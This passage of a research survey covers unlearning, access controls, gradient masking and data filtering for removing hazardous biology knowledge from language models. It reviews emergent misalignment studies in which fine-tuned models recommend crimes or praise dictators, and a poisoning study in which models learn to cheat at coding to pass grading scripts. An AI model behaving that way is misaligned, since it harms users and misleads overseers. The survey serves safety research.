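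The WMDP Benchmark also reports some evidence that removing related knowledge reduces more serious hazards. It compares Zephyr's accuracy on the published biology questions with its accuracy on 122 others that were set aside as too sensitive to publish. The two were similar both before and after RMU, so the apparent forgetting extended to material outside the benchmark. But the private questions also test single facts, so they can't show whether a model could work out a missing step from what it still knows. RMU may also have hidden the answers to both sets in the same way, rather than removed them.

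The benefit of removing hazardous knowledge also depends on how well the model reasons. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model might know hazardous facts without being able to assemble them. This limitation offers less protection as models get better at reasoning, and a model that can search the web may not need to remember a missing fact. Removing a fact therefore protects best when it is hard to deduce and hard to find elsewhere.

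Another response is to limit who can use the knowledge. Under *structured access*, a company gives ordinary users the unlearned model and gives approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research by AE Studio that similarly aims to restrict dual-use abilities as precisely as possible while keeping them available to trusted users.

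Developers can also add protection outside the weights. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes controls on the training data, the training process, and the deployed system, including its inputs, outputs and tools. Controls on the deployed system have an advantage when a lesson and a harmful plan need the same fact, because they can consider the whole request and allow the fact only for the lesson. But they can fail when a user disguises the request, which was one of the reasons for unlearning.

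These access controls don't work once a company has published the original model's weights. Structured access also requires the company to verify who its users are and what they intend. An immunology student without approval would still get the unlearned model, including any damage to its knowledge of virology.

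## How training joins concepts or keeps them apart

Training determines how entangled dangerous knowledge is with the rest of a model, before developers apply unlearning or access controls. Training on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad answer can change a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. Other training methods can confine most of what a model learns about a subject to a few weights, which the developer then deletes.

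### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. The rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

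Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it. The implied intent behind the code seems to matter too.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

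Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, had the same effect when the scores rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

A developer might train a model to give wrong answers about pathogens to keep hazardous knowledge from attackers. These results suggest that such training could damage the model's behaviour far outside biology, because wrong answers about health and science were among the training sets that caused broad misalignment.

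### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the same 44 test questions and measured how much the average strength of each feature had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.
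3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. They subtracted those directions from the activations of the misaligned models, to see whether the misalignment went away.

The most effective feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its strength also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

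Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning set more likely, which lowers the training loss. But the character also has other habits, and the model picks these up along with the bad advice.

However, one character doesn't account for all the misbehavior. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase them. Models trained on different wrong answers also misbehaved in different ways, and a single misalignment score would hide all of these differences.

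*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. After fine-tuning, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker. Steering aligned models with single features caused misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

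Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, with the same neuron in the original model. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Such reuse would make side effects likely even if every neuron had a single clear function. Suppose a neuron adds "reckless" to the activation when a character in a story takes a stupid risk. If fine-tuning makes it fire on medical questions too, the model can give worse medical advice without learning anything new. The same change may also make the neuron fire on questions about money.

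### Shared parts, before and after fine-tuning

If different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same structure, separately trained models should share it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, by how far each one moved the activation towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

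They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. Five heads therefore account for much of the effect, although these rates come from only nine questions with 16 answers each. The remaining misalignment must depend on other parts of the model, especially in the medical version.

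Nadaf looked for the shared structure before any misalignment training, in the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represented the speaker. The four leading directions of this difference had an average overlap of 0.51 between subjects such as code and sports, measured with the same subspace score used for kinds of refusal, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

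Writing style does not explain most of the persona structure, since the shared persona directions had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared style directions. Style directions had an overlap of 0.80 across subjects, which was even higher than the overlap for persona directions.

Deleting the persona directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while deleting random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. This is good evidence that, in this model, the persona directions exist before the fine-tuning and can produce the misalignment.

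The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn (its score fell from 0.90 to 0), which makes the result harder to interpret. Bad advice in one field may be part of the same disposition, or the deletion may have prevented the model from representing any bad adviser. The score for narrow bad advice comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that raises alignment everywhere would lower that score.

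Timing also mattered. Deleting the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment, so a developer who found the shared structure after fine-tuning would have much less control over it.

### Other explanations for the spread

A persona is only one possible explanation. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. On the *inference* account, a model uses bad examples as evidence about who wrote them and updates its representation of the author, which affects its output on every subject. On the *accumulation* account, fine-tuning changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to control other behaviour.

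Some of Nadaf's own results fit the inference account only weakly. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the same step on code for a security course, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two had in common. By a measure that ignores step size, ordinary friendly chat moved the model further in that direction than insecure code did. The educational control that made the original result striking also did not work in this smaller model. After full fine-tuning, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure versions, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% in the educational ones.

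Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. They measure similarity in the original model, before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the training prompts)

The distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.2. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 overstates how precise the forecast is, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that gave the best result. A developer can still compute the distances before training and use them to decide which subjects to test first.

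The format of the examples had a large effect too. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. It also changed the direction of the effect inside the model.

| Pair of training sets | Model | Cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes in music and art | Qwen | 0.80 |
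| Medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. So there is no single direction that a developer can find in one misaligned model and delete from all others. As the table shows, the three training sets in the experiment on shared attention heads all consist of requests for advice, so some of the sharing could come from that format and not from misalignment.

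These results are compatible with persona features. A feature for reckless characters could become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same relationship with distance. But the results count against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with an evil character on every subject, because when the researchers instructed a model to behave maliciously, its answers showed no such relationship.

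Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. Both accounts predict this, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Some of the measured misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that the misalignment rate doesn't separate the two, and that the rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge model and the cutoff. The paper's own benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, along with ability, coherence and refusal, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

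For values, emergent misalignment is strong evidence of behavioural entanglement, since training a model on one kind of bad answer reliably changes other kinds of answers too. It is weaker evidence that models represent "being good" as one thing, because the shared structure depends on the model and the format, and several features contribute different kinds of misbehaviour.

The connection can also help developers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code. Correcting the model on one subject therefore reduced misbehaviour on others without fully undoing the training that had misaligned it.

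### Limiting what each example can change

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so training on one subject can alter weights the model uses for another. A developer could try to restrict those changes, but the restriction has to cover the right weights. When Nadaf only blocked weight updates along the persona directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Blocking the directions of weight change that several misaligned models shared worked somewhat better, but it also made the model much less able to portray a competent villain on request.

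*Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) chooses in advance which weights each training example can change, so it doesn't need to search for shared directions. During training, each weight has a gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would change the loss. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In most of the paper's applications, the mask is 1 for weights the example can change and 0 for the rest.

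*Selective gradient masking*, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applies the mask directly to each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

Suppose a biology text gives a gradient of 2 for each of two weights, one reserved for biology and one for general use, and the step size is 0.1. The biology weight falls by 0.2, and the general weight stays the same because its mask is 0. The earlier method instead masks the gradients at a layer's output, which also alters the gradients of weights in earlier layers and lets biology text change some of the general weights.

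Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the subject they plan to remove. In a model with 254 million weights, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The developer then trains the model differently on each of three groups of text.

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
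| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as something else | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero. The training in the second row prepares the model for this step, because the model learns to predict other text with those weights switched off. The same method produced the six models that Wybitul and colleagues compared, which had different degrees of separation.

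### Why unlabelled text goes to the right place

Nobody can label all the biology in a large body of text, so some of it will be in the unlabelled group, and training on that group can change any weight. Most of what the model learns from this unlabelled biology still ends up in the biology weights. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*.

One possible reason is that a neuron that fires strongly on a text learns more from it, because the gradient for its output weight is its output multiplied by an error signal. Training on labelled examples has already made the biology neurons fire on biology. Suppose a biology neuron has an output of 2 on an unlabelled biology text, and a general neuron has an output of 0.5. With an error signal of 1 and a step size of 0.1, their output weights change by 0.2 and 0.05. The next time the text appears, the biology neuron adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the correction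 and the general neuron adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Deleting the biology neuron would remove 94% of what the model had just learned.

Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 64 million weights, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the subject to remove. Without any masking, Spanish text changed the Spanish weights much more than English text did, relative to the weights' size, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the general weights. Size can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained, and the researchers think the direction of the updates also matters.

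To measure what remained, they compared the model with ordinary ones that had seen known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But two languages are much easier to tell apart than immunology and virology, so leakage between related subjects could be far higher.

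### What masking removed from a Wikipedia model

The biology test is closer to the developer's problem. Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and compared masking with two filters applied before training. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

At any given level of general ability, the masked model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model did. The higher loss was spread over many biology words, so it didn't come from a few extreme failures. Masking also made training less efficient. The paper gives the compute penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The penalty was larger in the language test, where the masked model had about the same loss on English as a model trained with 1% of the Spanish left in had reached after 80% of its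 training.

On the related subjects, the masked model did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. Shilov and colleagues think it learned the parts of medicine and chemistry that aren't biology, while much of the biology in those articles went into the weights they later deleted. A developer who wants to keep immunology would need to know which parts the model kept, and an average over medicine, chemistry and earth science doesn't show that.

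The researchers then tried to restore the lost biology knowledge by fine-tuning each model on a mixture that was half biology text. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
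| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model needed seven times as much text to recover as the model that had unlearned biology after training with RMU, so masking probably removes knowledge that RMU only hides. Part of the masked model's advantage over the weak filter comes from its lower general ability, since in the later stages it recovered at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model with equally low general ability.

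Masking doesn't always work this well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised passages to certain neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and the longer it trained, the more removing them damaged its predictions on new text. Separate updates evidently don't guarantee that the rest of the model can work without the reserved neurons. Selective gradient masking may do better because it switches the reserved weights off for some of the training text, but the two studies also differ in what they tried to isolate.

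### Filtering the training data

A simpler way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove the texts that contain it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach in models whose weights anyone can download. According to Shilov and colleagues, the study showed that filtering withstands fine-tuning attacks better than unlearning does.

The main loss from filtering is harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the study's classifier for hazardous biology had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would catch 98 but remove about 223 documents in total (98 ÷ 0.44), about 125 of them harmless. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data. Many of the false alarms probably came from nearby fields, since harmless documents about viruses look most like hazardous ones. The model would have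 learned immunology from those documents.

Raising the filter's cutoff would keep more harmless documents but also let more hazardous ones through. Dangerous material can also appear in different formats. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for turning a scientific paper into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping the technical content. A filter that recognises only the style of research papers would miss these lectures and exams.

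A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. If an attacker pastes in a passage on how a virus escapes antibodies, the model may be able to explain and apply it, because it keeps its general skill at reading biology. *Deep Ignorance* found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect it in masked ones too.

Later work found a problem with judging training texts one at a time. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When the researchers mixed in clean examples until only 20% showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% with that instruction but did not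 change without it.

Their explanation is that the instruction and the task always occurred together in the first set, so nothing in the data linked the cheating to the instruction specifically. The clean examples had a similar task without the instruction, which made the instruction the best predictor of cheating. The same texts can therefore be harmless in one collection and harmful in another, and a filter that checks each text separately can't detect the difference. The evidence comes from fine-tuning small models on constructed data, so we don't know how often this happens in pretraining.

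### Errors, cost and shared knowledge

Masking's advantage over filtering is clearest when labels are wrong. In the language test, a filter's effect weakened quickly when it missed even a little Spanish, because the model learned from every missed text as usual. Masking's effect weakened more slowly. This difference could grow with model size. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models would need more accurate filters. Leakage under masking, by contrast, fell as models grew.

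That trend covers only models with up to 64 million weights, and the largest masked model had 254 million. The masked models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the researchers measured prediction loss instead. They removed a broad subject that made up almost 4% of the training text, probably more than dangerous knowledge would in a real collection. With fewer labelled examples, the reserved weights might not specialise enough for absorption to work. Filtering has a much longer record in practice, since companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic already filter their pretraining data.

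A 5% compute penalty is a serious expense for a large model. Filtering avoids it, and in the Wikipedia test both filtered models ended with slightly better general ability than an unfiltered one, because all their training was on other text. But masking can produce both of the models needed for structured access in one training run, since the model keeps its knowledge of biology until the deletion. A company that filters would have to train a second model or teach the first one biology later, which may work less well than including it from the start.

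Neither filtering nor masking can separate the harmful and harmless uses of a single fact. With filtering, the developer has to either keep or remove a text about how antibodies bind to a virus. With masking, the developer can also leave the text unlabelled, and then the outcome depends on which neurons it activates. Absorption protects against missed labels because it treats similar texts alike, so it could also remove some of the immunology that the developer wants to keep, if that material resembles the labelled virology texts.
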